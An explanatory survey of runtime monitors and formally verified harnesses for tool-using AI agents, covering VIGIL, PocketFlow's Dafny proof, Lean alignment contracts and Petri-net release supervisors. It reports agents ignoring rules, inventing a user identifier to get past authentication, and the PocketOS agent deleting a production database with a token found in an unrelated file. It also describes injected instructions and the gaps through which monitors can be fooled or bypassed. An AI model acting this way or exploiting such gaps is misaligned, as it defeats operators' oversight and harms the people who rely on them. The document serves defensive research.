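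VIGIL first converts the run into a list of events, each with an action, named arguments, a success or failure status and a short extract of the output. A language model then translates the skill's rules into a small formal language, using only names that occur in the run. Finally, a constraint solver checks whether the recorded events contradict any rule and identifies the call responsible. The dashcam rule becomes:

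consume(x) ⇒ an earlier event validated the same x

VIGIL can block a pending call that breaks a rule of the form "never A" or "A only after B". If the rule is "A must be followed by B", as with the payment and its confirmation, VIGIL has to wait until the run ends to detect a violation, and by then it is too late to block a call.

Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 runs they had labelled by hand. It found 69 of the 72 violations (95.8% recall) and wrongly flagged 8 of the 80 compliant runs, so 89.6% of its alerts were correct. AgentSpec and Progent, which check individual calls, found 34 and 40 violations, and a language-model judge that read each whole run found 48. The test somewhat favours VIGIL, because the researchers kept a violation only if they could identify the broken rule and the responsible events in the record. On AgentDojo, where a single call usually reveals the violation,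 VIGIL and the language-model judge did almost equally well.

VIGIL's errors match two of the assumptions behind any runtime guarantee. It missed a violation in which an agent ran a script that wrote an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original file. The rules required an integrity check between those two steps, but the record contained only the call to the script. VIGIL assumes the record is complete and treats any unrecorded action as not having happened. It therefore misses forbidden acts that weren't recorded and raises a false alarm if a required check was done but not recorded.

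In one false alarm, VIGIL flagged a user's rescheduling of a single meeting because the language model had dropped the word "bulk" when translating a rule that restricted bulk changes to a calendar. Li and colleagues stress that the model only drafts rules and that deterministic software reaches every verdict. But the drafting error caused this wrong verdict, so the language model belongs in the trusted base whenever nobody reviews its translations.

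A second study covered 216 runs with published skills from companies such as NVIDIA, Databricks and Cloudflare. The researchers replaced external command-line tools with stand-ins that only logged calls, so VIGIL didn't block any real effects. VIGIL raised 44 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 34 as violations. In some, the agent ignored a clear rule. For example, a Databricks skill told the agent to stop if a command-line tool was older than version 0.292.0, but it carried on after its check failed to confirm the version.

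In other cases the published rules were defective. NVIDIA's skills set no limit on retries, so an agent kept resubmitting failed jobs to expensive graphics processors. NVIDIA acknowledged the cost concern. Skills from the security firm Trail of Bits covered a memory checker and two testing tools, but no document in the set stated that using them together required switching off the testing tools' memory limits. The researchers took that rule from the memory checker's own documentation, so a monitor given only the skills' explicit rules could not have enforced it.

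### What the record must contain

Rules about past events also need someone to record those events. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs through MonPoly, an existing monitor for rules about time and data. They used AgentDojo and STAC, a collection of 483 attacks in which harmless-looking steps lead up to a harmful one. Their five general rules required approval before the agent deleted something, disabled a protection, moved money, sent data out or changed a device or setting.

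The rules flagged 71.8% of the STAC attacks and 70.1% of successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o. They also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, far too many for automatic blocking. This happened because none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contained an approval, and only six STAC attacks had a recognisable approval call. "No deletion without approval" effectively became "no deletion", which a list of forbidden verbs could enforce equally well.

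Adding an approval field to AgentDojo would not fix this, because the user speaks only once, at the start, and can never answer a proposal. In τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, the user takes about seven turns per run, and Kekatos and colleagues found permission before a change in 52.5% of 1,980 runs. AgentDojo, τ-bench and STAC all lack timestamps, so the researchers had to write their own logs to test rules such as "export only within 24 hours of consent". MonPoly allowed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export at 48 hours. This shows that the rule can be expressed, but it doesn't measure how often real agents break it.

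Where the recordings contained useful history, more specific rules worked better. On banking tasks, the researchers replaced the general rule about money with one that flagged only transfers to payees who had not appeared in earlier account data. False alarms fell from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, but detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%.

An attacker could exploit the new rule by planting one line formatted like an account entry. The monitor then accepted the attacker as a known payee in 94% of the runs it had previously flagged. The researchers then required the payee to appear in the answer to a lookup that the agent had actually made. This blocked the attack completely without changing detection or false alarms. The two versions of the rule gave identical results on the original recordings, so a test without an attacker would not have revealed the weakness. The stronger version still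 assumes that the account service can be trusted.

Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for every event, including the time, the recipient, an approval identifier, the source of the data and the state before and after the action. Harness developers can also use this list to test a proposed policy, because a rule that depends on a fact the harness never records cannot be enforced, whatever formal language it is written in.

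### Safe actions and unfinished tasks

Suppose the shop's customers complain that the agent isn't helping them. The owner may have relied on a monitor to enforce a policy that it can't enforce, such as "every complaint gets a reply". The shop then needs a mechanism that acts on complaints, perhaps a timer that passes old ones to a person. The policy may instead be enforceable but wrong, like the calendar rule without "bulk", and then someone has to rewrite it. Or the rule may be right and the monitor may work, but the agent keeps repeating a refused refund request without supplying the missing order number. In that case the monitor prevents an unauthorised refund, but the customer with the broken lamp still gets no help.

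Soundness and transparency allow this last outcome. Soundness only keeps violations from taking effect, and transparency protects runs in which every proposal complies, so neither requires the agent to find a compliant way to finish the task after a refusal. Researchers therefore also measure the safe success rate, the share of all tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking the policy.

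Sah (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, tested run-time checks on the airline and retail tasks in τ-bench with two models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. The checks intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, yet the safe success rate stayed below 5% in most settings. After a refusal, GPT-OSS-20B recovered in 21% of cases on simpler tasks and in almost none on complex retail tasks.

Besides the unfinished tasks, some runs reached their goal unsafely because the model invented a user identifier and so got past the required authentication. Better recovery would not have prevented this; the check needed to confirm that the identifier came from the customer. The size of the effect is uncertain. Dantas and colleagues note that the finding comes from this one study and needs independent replication, and both models were small.

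A benchmark can distinguish failure to complete a task from unsafe side effects by checking the final state of the system for each. *OSGuard* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, keeps the original test of whether the agent completed the task and adds checks on files, settings and other data that the agent should not have changed. When the task is to delete a user's YouTube history, an agent that also deletes unrelated browsing history completes the task but fails the run, and the evaluator records which safety condition it broke.

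## PocketFlow, a harness proved safe for every typed action

A benchmark such as OSGuard tests only some of the possible runs. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) set out to prove that a harness keeps to its policy in every run, even when the language model behaves adversarially. They chose PocketFlow, an agent framework of about a hundred lines. As far as they know, nobody had formally verified an agent framework in this way before.

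The documentation page *Pocket Flow* describes an agent as a graph of nodes connected by labelled edges. Each node does one job, such as reading a file or asking the model what to do next, and returns an action. The dispatch loop follows the edge with that action's label to the next node. Moon and Varshney verified this loop against a policy with three rules: the agent may read files only inside a workspace folder, may call only the tools on an approved list, and must stop after a fixed number of steps.

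### A model that may return any action

The proof is in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks claims about a program before it runs. Moon and Varshney represent the language model as a method with no body. The verifier treats the method's result as an arbitrary value of a type called Action, which has four variants. Verification researchers call such an arbitrary value "havoc". The verifier accepts the proof only if the policy holds at every step for every value the method could return.

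Suppose the workspace folder is /work. The model might request /work/notes.txt, then /home/anna/keys.txt, and then repeat the second request a thousand times. Like the proof about the shop's refund total, this proof holds whether the cause is a planted instruction, a flaw in the model's training, a plan of its own or anything else.

The actions have to be narrow. Moon and Varshney note that if one variant were "run this shell command", the guarantee would be no better than the control over the shell.

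### The soundness theorem

An abstract specification describes what a safe harness may do at its boundary with the outside world, and an operational model describes the steps of the dispatch loop. A refinement proof shows that every step the loop can take matches a step of the specification.

Write u for a state of the specification and s for a state of the operational model. On an action a, the specification moves from u to u′ and emits an event f, while the operational model moves from s to s′ and emits an event e. An event records what crosses the boundary, such as a file read, or "no effect" if the loop rejects the action. P* is the policy for steps of the specification, P is the policy for steps of the operational model, and ~ marks states or events that the proof pairs with each other. Refinement then has three conditions:

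1. The starting states match: u₀ ~ s₀.
2. If u ~ s and the operational model can step from s to s′ on action a, emitting e, then the specification can step from u to some u′ on the same action, emitting some f, with u′ ~ s′ and f ~ e.
3. For steps matched in this way, P*(u, a, f, u′) ⇒ P(s, a, e, s′).

The soundness theorem is:

(for every action sequence, each step of the specification satisfies P*) ∧ (the operational model refines the specification) ⇒ (for every action sequence, each step of the operational model satisfies P)

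It also assumes that both machines have a next step for every action, so no request can leave them without a defined response.

The proof is by induction over an arbitrary action sequence a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on. By condition 1, the two machines start in matching states. If a₀ is a request for /work/notes.txt, the operational model emits a read event, and by condition 2 the specification has a step that ends in a matching state. If a₁ is a request for /home/anna/keys.txt, the loop rejects it and emits a no-effect event, and condition 2 again gives a matching step. Repeating this builds a run of the specification on the same actions. The specification is safe for every action sequence, so each step of this run satisfies P*. By condition 3, each step of the operational model then satisfies P.

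Dafny also has to verify the two premises. For the first, it checks that the specification starts in a safe state and that every step preserves safety. For the second, the proof needs an invariant, a set of facts true in every state the loop can reach. For PocketFlow, one of these facts is that the length of the recorded history matches the step counter.

### From modelled events to real effects

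The theorem is about events in a model, but an operator wants to know what happens to actual files and money. The paper's Corollary 3.3 therefore adds the premise that every externally visible effect of the running system corresponds to an event in the model. Moon and Varshney call this premise effect exclusivity. If it holds, every such effect satisfies the policy. The premise combines complete mediation with correspondence between the model and the running system.

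Suppose a developer writes a node that summarises documents and has it fetch missing pages directly from the web. The dispatch loop emits the same events as before, but the web request is a real effect that no event represents, so the corollary no longer applies. PocketFlow has no built-in tools or connections to language models, so developers have many chances to make this mistake when they write those parts, which are the most likely to access the network.

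*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues more generally that formal verification derives guarantees about fully specified rules and symbols, whereas the real world rarely fits such a description. This objection applies to the corollary, because someone has to find out whether the events account for everything the program can do, but not to the soundness theorem, because a set of typed actions and events is a fully specified system.

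### What the guarantee still trusts

Moon and Varshney's trusted base consists of the policy, the pairings between states and events, effect exclusivity, the code that turns the language model's output into actions, and Dafny. It excludes the model, its training and its prompts.

The policy is easy to get subtly wrong. The PocketFlow proof requires every path the agent reads to start with the name of the workspace folder. The path /work/../home/anna/keys.txt starts with /work but leads outside that folder, so the rule works only if other code resolves such paths first. The rule for tools checks only whether the tool is on the list. If the shop from the earlier example put its refund tool on the list, the policy would allow a £40,000 refund as well as a £40 one. The theorem can handle a policy that limits refund amounts, but somebody would have to write that policy and prove that the loop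 enforces it.

The pairings determine which events count as the same. If the proof paired a forbidden file read with "no effect", condition 3 would expose the mistake, because the read would violate P. Condition 3 cannot expose such a mistake if P does not cover the effect.

The parser turns the model's text into actions, and the loop checks every action it receives. If the parser misreads a request for one permitted file as a request for another, the mistake inconveniences the user without breaking the policy. But if the parser executes part of the model's text as code, that code can bypass the loop's checks.

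The trusted base includes both Dafny's verifier, which accepts the proof, and its compiler, which translates the verified program into Python. A developer who installs the ordinary PocketFlow package therefore runs code that the guarantee doesn't cover. Moon and Varshney tested the compiled program on mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. This is useful evidence about the compiler, but the test examined only the record, so it couldn't detect effects that the program failed to record.

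The operational model also leaves out concurrency, timing and hardware faults. If a developer ran two copies of the loop with a shared step counter and a limit of ten, both could read a count of nine and take another step, bringing the total to eleven. The proof doesn't rule this out because the model contains only one loop.

### A specification written by language models

Writing a specification and a refinement proof by hand takes a lot of expert work. Moon and Varshney automated this work with a seven-phase pipeline that was itself built on PocketFlow. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the specification, the operational model and the proof. If Dafny rejected a proof, the pipeline could send it back for repair.

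A language model's mistake in a proof does little harm, because the verifier will normally reject the proof. A bad specification is more dangerous. A language model that has read the code might write a specification that amounts to "the harness does whatever this code does", which is true but useless. The researchers therefore withhold the code from the step that writes the safety property, and give it a description of the interface and a template for the property. A later step sees the code and builds the formal model, but can't weaken the property.

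The researchers express the barrier as an equation stating that, given the interface description and the language model's weights, the property contains no further information about the code. But the description and the weights may themselves carry such information. An earlier phase with access to the code wrote the interface description, and PocketFlow has been public since 2024, so the language model may have seen it in training. The barrier makes a specification copied from the code less likely, but doesn't guarantee that the property's author knew nothing about the code.

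Each specification then has to pass three gates before the final verification:

- Resolution: the Dafny files must parse and have consistent types, within 30 seconds.
- Vacuity: the pipeline removes nearly all of the invariant and empties the proofs of the lemmas. Verification must now fail. If it still succeeds, the specification demands too little.
- Discrimination: a language model plants a plausible error in the proof file, and verification must fail again.

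Moon and Varshney ran the pipeline on two agents, with and without the barrier. Every dispatch path passed all three gates, and Dafny verified each one in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens.

The second agent nevertheless revealed a serious weakness in the gates. It was supposed to retrieve and read only documents on an approved list, but the property template had fields for file reads and tool calls and none for documents. With the barrier in place, the language model used the tool-call field for documents, and Dafny proved that every document in that field was on the approved list. Without the barrier, the language model left the field empty because it didn't fit documents. The property "every recorded tool call is on the approved list" was then true because no tool calls were ever recorded. This version passed all three gates even though its proof did not cover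 documents.

The researchers propose a further check that each safety statement applies to something that can happen, which should catch the empty field. That check would not show that the policy is the one people wanted. The vacuity and discrimination gates alter only the proof file and keep the main theorem fixed, so they test sensitivity to errors in the proof. If the operator had chosen /home as the workspace by mistake, every gate would still pass. Someone who knows what the agent is for has to find such an error, perhaps by marking which actions in a concrete list the harness should refuse.

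### How far the guarantee is independent of alignment

According to the paper's subtitle, its safety guarantees are "independent of alignment", meaning that they hold whether or not the model's aims match its developers'. In *Containment Verification*, the announcement of a seminar on the work, Moon says the proof applies to systems that are "narrow, general, superintelligent, aligned, misaligned, or adversarial". This is correct for the modelled boundary events, because the proof uses no facts about the model's aims.

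Many harms don't involve a forbidden event. A customer-service agent can falsely tell a customer that broken lamps don't qualify for a refund, and rules about files or tools would not catch it. An agent with permission to send email can send a cruel or misleading one through the approved tool. Moon and Varshney explicitly exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation, and they recommend combining their method with alignment training and other work on the model. A system with this guarantee still needs a well-behaved model for most of what its users care about.

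The theorem also doesn't cover faults below the harness. Moon and Varshney rank safety methods by strength, calling containment verification "universal" but sandboxing, which confines a program through the operating system, only "empirical". Operators audit and test sandboxes but usually don't prove them correct. The ranking is fair for the theorem but misleading for a deployment, where Moon and Varshney recommend a sandbox to help block routes around the dispatch loop.

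They also argue that their assumptions, unlike those behind alignment training, do not weaken as models become more capable. This is convincing for the dispatch loop, but less so for effect exclusivity. Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that Moon and Varshney cite, let a program gain privileges it should not have had, and it existed for nearly a decade before its disclosure in April 2026. Such a flaw can make effect exclusivity false even if nobody knows about it. A strong agent might find a flaw that a weak one probably never would, so a false assumption does more harm in practice as agents become more capable.

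### What has to be proved again after a change

The structure of the proof determines how much of it survives a change to the agent.

| Change | New proof | Other checks |
|---|---|---|
| A different language model | None | The parser still produces only valid actions |
| Another tool on the approved list | None, because the proof holds for any list | Every effect that the tool's own code can have |
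| A new kind of action | New cases in the specification, the policy and the refinement proof | No other route leads to the new effect |
| A different graph of nodes | The new or altered dispatch paths | The property template has a field for each important effect |
| A larger framework | A new operational model, pairings, invariant and refinement proof | Plug-ins, parallel calls, and any shell or network access |

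Adding a tool to the list is the most misleading change, because Dafny will report no error. The model records only that the agent called an approved tool. If the tool deletes a file, the model has no separate event for the deletion. To enforce a rule about deletions, an operator has to model them separately and make sure the tool can't perform one without going through the check.

PocketFlow has only four variants, so its proof gives little indication of how hard a larger framework would be to verify. Moon and Varshney name LangChain, a widely used framework, as a next target, and describe interfaces with dozens of variants and richer dispatch logic as the real engineering test. Language models may make the proofs easier to write. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reported that language models succeeded in 82% of attempts to generate formally verified code in Dafny, compared with 27%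 in Lean, another language for machine-checked proofs. People would still have to decide what the larger framework's policy should be and look for effects that the formal model omits.

### Alignment Contracts and the extraction of events

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) proves a related theorem for agents that look for security flaws in websites. These agents need to attack the client's systems but no one else's. In the paper's example, a client authorises GET and HEAD requests, the two HTTP methods meant for retrieving information, to subdomains of example.com. The agent may make up to 10,000 requests in total and report only to the operator's dashboard.

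Under a contract, the monitor allows an event only if it passes five tests: its target is in scope, its type is on the allowed list, it isn't on the forbidden list, it fits within the remaining budget, and any declared disclosure goes to an authorised recipient. In the example, a page on api.example.com redirects the agent to admin.example-corp.com. The monitor allows the first request but denies the second because the new address belongs to a different domain. It also denies a POST request, which could change data, and a request to evil.com prompted by a planted instruction.

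For a contract C and any finite sequence x of proposed events, write Run(C, x) for the events that the monitor lets through. The theorem is:

for every x, Run(C, x) satisfies C

The induction is the same as for the shop's refund total, but with five tests instead of one. David and colleagues checked the theorem in Lean. It holds for every contract, so an operator can lower the request budget without a new proof. The theorem is further from running code than Moon and Varshney's because the paper presents a formal model and leaves the implementation to others.

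Both theorems cover only mediated effects. David and colleagues call their version of the premise the Effect Observability Assumption. It requires every real effect in the chosen profile, whether it uses the network, a file or a program, to appear as an event that the monitor checks before the effect happens. They list three obligations that a deployment must meet before the theorem applies, and say that their Lean proof doesn't establish any of them.

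First, each effect must produce a correct event. This is difficult even for a domain name, because the name points to a numerical address that its owner can change. If the monitor approves a name and the network library then looks it up again, the request may go to a different machine. David and colleagues therefore translate the permitted names into fixed addresses and ports for a set interval, and repeat the translation when there is a change.

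Second, each event must reach the monitor before its effect occurs, and a denial must prevent that effect. Many web libraries follow redirects automatically. If the monitor checks only the agent's call to such a library, it checks the request to api.example.com but not the redirected request to admin.example-corp.com. The agent then contacts an unauthorised server even though the contract and the monitor's logic are correct.

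Third, the software that extracts events must declare every disclosure that the operator has chosen to model. The monitor doesn't read the contents of a request, so unless the extractor labels a password hidden in a web address as a disclosure, the monitor will treat it as an ordinary request to a permitted server. The basic network event doesn't include the path, so a contract that uses it can't distinguish a GET request for /users from a GET request for /delete-account, which might delete something on a badly designed site.

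Where the monitor observes the network determines which of these facts it can use. A check in the operating system's kernel can detect every connection the agent's programs open, including those opened by a script the agent has just written. But web traffic is normally encrypted before it reaches the kernel, so the check can read the address and port but can't tell GET from POST. A check inside the agent's web tool can read the request method before encryption, but it misses connections that a script opens itself.

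David and colleagues therefore require a contract about HTTP methods to use a check with access to the request's method, such as a tool wrapper, a browser interface or a web proxy that reads the unencrypted request. An operator can also cover scripts by having the operating system block every connection except the one to the proxy.

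## A release agent supervised by a Petri net

PocketFlow's policy lets an agent reuse an approved tool until it reaches the step limit. That would be a poor rule for releasing software, because a manager who approves one release hasn't approved the next. Order matters too, since the tests should run before the release. Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, enforce such rules with a Petri net, a type of diagram for processes that produce and use up resources.

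Their example is an agent that plans a patch, runs tests and a security scan, asks a person for approval and then deploys the patch. An attacker hides an instruction in the bug description telling the agent to deploy immediately. If the language model is the only safeguard, the patch may go live untested, and the company can't undo the release.

### An approval that one deployment uses up

A Petri net consists of places, which hold marks, and transitions, which represent actions or events. A transition can fire only if its input places hold the marks it needs. When it fires, it removes those marks and puts new ones in its output places. The numbers of marks in all the places together form the marking, which is the net's state. (Most writers call the marks "tokens", but Gu and Zhu avoid the word because it also means the pieces of text that language models process.)

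For approvals, the net needs one place, "approved", and two transitions, "approve" and "deploy". When a person approves a release, "approve" fires and adds a mark to the place. "Deploy" removes a mark when it fires, so it can't fire while the place is empty, however the agent words its request.

Suppose the place starts with M₀ marks, and that there have since been a approvals and d deployments. The number of marks left is:

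M = M₀ + a − d

A place can't hold fewer than zero marks, so:

d ≤ a + M₀

The number of deployments therefore never exceeds the number of initial approvals plus those granted later. If the place starts empty, every deployment needs its own approval, so after two approvals and two deployments, a third deployment has to wait for another approval. A finite automaton, a formal model of a program with a fixed number of states, can't enforce this rule for an unlimited number of approvals. It would need a separate state for each possible number of unused approvals, whereas the net needs only this one place.

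Programs often record an approval as a flag instead, such as "approved = yes". Reading the flag doesn't change it, so an agent that deploys once can deploy again on the same approval. A net can contain the same mistake if "deploy" puts the mark back after taking it. Gu and Zhu call a condition "tested" if the action leaves it in place and "spent" if the action uses it up. The designer has to choose one for every condition. The approval should be spent, but the condition that no incident has frozen releases should only be tested, because a deployment doesn't start a freeze.

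Budgets work like approvals. A place might start with 100 marks and lose one with each tool call. A mark can also carry data, such as a digest (a short fingerprint computed from the approved patch). If "deploy" accepts only a mark whose digest matches the patch being deployed, the agent can't use an approval for one patch to deploy another.

*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes how an approved action can happen twice even when the system issues a single-use token, a code it rejects the second time, for each approved action. A user confirms a $500 transfer, and the transfer succeeds, but the acknowledgement gets lost. The agent asks again, the system issues a new token for the same confirmation, and the money goes out twice, though each token was used only once. In 10,152 runs with uncertain outcomes, agents proposed an equivalent action again 39.8% of the time,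 and 58% of the time after a lost acknowledgement. A system that tracked only used tokens issued a new one for every such request.

In the Petri net, only a person's decision may add a mark to "approved". If issuing a token also added one, the inequality would still be true, but *a* would no longer be the number of human approvals.

### Four checks on each proposal

The harness executes a proposed tool call only if it passes four checks:

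1. The interface can match the text to one of the net's transitions that this agent may trigger.
2. A validator accepts the call's arguments, for example because the target server is on an approved list.
3. The net holds the marks that the transition needs.
4. The supervisor, a table computed beforehand, permits the transition at the current marking.

The injected "deploy now" fails the third check because "approved" is empty. The agent receives the refusal as an error message and may propose something else.

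Gu and Zhu simulated 10,000 runs at each of several attack rates, using a script in place of a language model. The script proposed the correct next step most of the time, but sometimes proposed a legitimate step too early. In up to half of its proposals, an injected instruction made it propose deploying immediately. A classifier that blocked most of the injected proposals still allowed unauthorised deployments in about 15% of runs when there was no attack, because it was meant to catch injected proposals, not deployments that the script itself proposed too early. The four checks allowed no unauthorised deployments and every run finished its task, but the checks refused about 1.5 harmless proposals per run.

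The net's rules already exclude unauthorised deployments, so finding none in the simulation adds little evidence of safety. The completion rate may not carry over to real agents, because the script always continued correctly after a refusal, while the small language models in Sah's tests often didn't.

### Events that the harness cannot refuse

The harness can block the agent's tool calls, but it can't prevent a failed test, a person's decision or an incident that takes down a server. Supervisory control theory, which Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed in the 1980s, calls such events uncontrollable. A supervisor can disable only controllable events, so it must keep the system out of any state in which an uncontrollable event could cause a violation.

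*Supervisory control synthesis for multilevel DES with local buses* (2025) lists three properties of a supervisor computed by this theory. The supervised system meets every modelled requirement, the supervisor restricts only controllable events, and the system can always reach an acceptable end state.

For the release agent, the forbidden markings are those in which a release has gone live during a freeze. Write Q for the set of all markings the net can reach and B for the forbidden ones. The computation starts with every marking that isn't forbidden:

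W₀ = Q \ B

It then repeatedly removes the markings from which one uncontrollable event leads out of the current set:

Wⱼ₊₁ = the markings in Wⱼ from which no uncontrollable event leads outside Wⱼ

Since Q is finite, the removals must stop, leaving a fixed point K* that another round would not change. The supervisor permits an action only if it leads to a marking in K*. If the run starts in K*, it stays there, because permitted actions end in K* and no uncontrollable event leads out of it. K* has the same function as the recoverable states in Simplex.

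Suppose the company's infrastructure completes a rollout by itself once the agent has started it. The computation first removes the markings in which a release went live during a freeze. It then removes the marking with a rollout under way during a freeze, because the harness can't stop the rollout from finishing. In the next round it removes the marking with a rollout under way and no freeze, because an incident could start a freeze at any moment. The marking in which the agent has an approval but hasn't started the rollout remains in K*, since the harness can still refuse to start the rollout. The supervisor therefore has to refuse every rollout to keep the run in K*.

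A supervisor that refuses every action is safe but prevents the task from finishing. Gu and Zhu therefore also remove markings from which no run within the remaining set can reach an end state. End states include a live release and a task abandoned after failed tests. Removing these markings may allow an uncontrollable event to lead from a remaining marking to a removed one, so the computation alternates between the two kinds of removal until neither changes the set. They prove that a safe supervisor under which the task can always finish exists if and only if the starting marking remains in the set. The resulting supervisor permits every action that any other such supervisor could permit.

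The computation happens before the agent runs, and each decision at run time is a table lookup. The release net has only about 30 reachable markings, but the number can grow exponentially with a net's size. A company with hundreds of concurrent tasks might have trouble computing the table at all.

### A release that can still be stopped

The release agent needs another step that the supervisor can block after the rollout has started. In Gu and Zhu's repaired design, the infrastructure finishes the rollout in a staging area that users can't see, and the agent makes a separate "publish" call to make the release live. If an incident happens during the rollout, the harness blocks that call until the freeze ends. The agent can also abort the release.

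| Rollout | Reachable markings | Markings left after both kinds of removal | Can a release go live? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One phase, assuming the harness can stop its completion | 30 | 28 | Yes |
| One phase, with completion uncontrollable | 30 | 24 | No |
| Two phases, with completion uncontrollable | 32 | 30 | Yes |

In the table's first design, the model wrongly labels the completion of a rollout as something the harness can refuse. A supervisor computed from that model would let rollouts start, and a real rollout could then go live during a freeze.

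Even the 24 markings left in the one-phase design depend on the unrealistic assumption that the supervisor can prevent the person from approving. It does this to avoid approvals that the agent can never use. When Gu and Zhu also treated human decisions and test results as uncontrollable, only six markings remained, all of them end states. The starting marking was not among them, so that design has no safe supervisor that can always finish. The two-phase design works whether or not human decisions and test results are treated as uncontrollable.

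The finding applies beyond software releases. Suppose an agent schedules a mass email that a mailing service will send an hour later, and a manager may withdraw permission during that hour. The harness then needs a way to cancel the email, or it shouldn't let the agent schedule it.

### The cost of repeated proposals

In a factory, a machine event that the supervisor disables doesn't happen, but a language model can propose a refused action again, and each attempt requires another call to the model. Gu and Zhu show that a supervisor that refuses as little as possible at each marking can cause far more refusals over a whole run than a stricter one.

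Suppose the release agent may run the tests and the security scan in either order. After the tests but before the scan, it proposes a premature deployment with probability 0.9 each time, perhaps because of an injected instruction. The most permissive supervisor lets the agent run the tests first and then refuses each premature deployment, which adds about 4.4 expected refusals to the run. A supervisor that requires the scan first adds only about 1.2, because the agent never finishes the tests with the scan still to run. Requiring the scan first reduces expected refusals here when that probability exceeds 43/60, or about 72%.

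These figures assume that a refusal doesn't change what the agent is likely to propose next, which is doubtful for a language model that reads its own error messages. Safety doesn't depend on that assumption, because the stricter supervisor only removes options from a supervisor that is already safe. If the probabilities are wrong, the operator pays for unnecessary calls, but no forbidden release occurs.

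### From the net to the running system

The proofs so far cover only the net. Gu and Zhu state four assumptions under which the running system is also safe. Here x denotes a state of the running system, including all its files, credentials and messages, and x ~ M means that the marking M describes x correctly.

- A1, initial correspondence: the starting state matches the starting marking, x₀ ~ M₀.
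- A2, step correspondence: if x ~ M and the harness executes an admitted action or records an outside event, the new state matches the new marking. If the agent takes an internal step, such as drafting text, the new state still matches the old marking.
- A3, safety reflection: if x ~ M and M isn't forbidden, then x is safe.
- A4, complete mediation: (a) every consequential action that the agent causes passes the four checks before it executes, and (b) the harness authenticates every outside event and records it in the net as an uncontrollable event that can occur at the current marking.

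The theorem is:

A1 ∧ A2 ∧ A3 ∧ A4 ∧ (the supervisor is safe on the net) ⇒ every state that the running system reaches from x₀ is safe

The proof is by induction over the steps of the running system. It shows that after each step, the current state matches the current marking and the supervised net can reach that marking. Both are true at the start, by A1.

By A4, every later step is an admitted action, a recorded event or an internal step. An internal step, such as drafting a patch, doesn't change the marking, and by A2 the marking still describes the system. If the agent takes an admitted action, such as starting a rollout, all four checks have accepted the call, so the supervised net can make the same move, and by A2 the new marking matches the new state. The same holds for a recorded event, such as an incident, because a supervisor never disables an uncontrollable event. The two facts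 therefore hold after every step. Since the supervisor is safe on the net, it never reaches a forbidden marking, and by A3 every state of the running system is safe.

Gu and Zhu call the harness "certified" because its guarantees rest on proofs instead of tests. The proof of this theorem assumes A2. Unlike PocketFlow's refinement proof, which links two formal models, A2 links a model to real services, some run by other companies, so engineers have to support it by inspection and testing.

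### One false assumption at a time

Gu and Zhu give five cases to show that every assumption is necessary. In each case, one assumption or one half of A4 is false while everything else holds.

The starting marking can be wrong. Suppose a developer adds an approval while testing the harness and forgets to remove it before the system goes into service. M₀ is then 1, although nobody has approved anything. The inequality d ≤ a + M₀ therefore allows one deployment without a human decision, even though the harness counts correctly from then on.

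The interface can match a call to the wrong transition. In Gu and Zhu's example, it treats a call that deletes the production database as one that deletes the staging database, a copy for testing. For the release agent, the interface might treat a deployment to the production server as one to a test server. The net would then record a test deployment even though customers had received the patch.

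Gu and Zhu consider the interface the part most prone to error in practice, and Xu and colleagues have measured some relevant errors. They tested 324 pairs of calls that had the same effect but differed in form. With rules written for each tool, their system failed to recognise the second call in 0.9% of pairs, down from 13.9%. When they deliberately labelled tools with side effects as read-only, the system allowed unsafe actions in 9,302 of 9,584 cases, compared with none when the labels were correct. It could detect tampering with labels but not errors in authentic ones.

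The list of forbidden markings can be incomplete. Suppose the release agent can upload build files to a public site, and one of those files contains the company's deployment key. The net records the upload correctly, but the designers listed only releases during a freeze as forbidden. The supervisor permits the upload because the resulting marking is not on the list, and the key leaks.

An agent can also act without going through the harness. If the release agent has a shell and the deployment key, it can call the deployment service directly. The patch then goes live even though the "approved" place is still empty and the supervisor has not permitted the deployment.

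A similar failure happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, quoted in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, said that a coding agent working on a routine staging task had deleted the production database with one call to the hosting provider. According to an account listed by the AI Incident Database (2026), the agent had found the token it needed for the call in a file unrelated to its task.

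In the fifth case, the harness mediates every action but misses an outside event. At 14:00 an incident freezes releases. The engineers on duty announce the freeze in their chat room, but nobody reports it to the harness. At 14:02 the agent asks to publish a staged release. The net still shows no freeze, so all four checks pass and the release goes live.

### Why isolation does not secure outside events

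To ensure that actions are mediated, Gu and Zhu recommend a sandbox together with a credential broker, a trusted service that alone holds the keys the tools need. Anthropic uses this arrangement when its coding agent Claude Code runs on the web. As Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains, the agent's sandbox contains only a limited credential. A proxy outside the sandbox checks each request to change a code repository, for instance to confirm that it affects only the configured branch, and then attaches the real credential. *Proof of Execution* (2026) formally assumes the same arrangement. If only the component that carries out effects holds the credentials, its record of those effects will be complete. One forgotten copy of a key, like the PocketOS token, makes this assumption false.

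None of this helps with the 14:00 incident. A sandbox can keep the agent from reaching the deployment service, but it can't make a monitoring system or an engineer report a freeze.

How reliably events reach the harness depends on where they come from. The response to an admitted tool call returns to the harness because the harness made the call. The company can require human approvals to go through the harness's own authenticated form, so that an approval sent by email has no effect. Incidents and rollout completions happen outside the harness, so their sources have to report them over an authenticated channel before the harness admits the next action.

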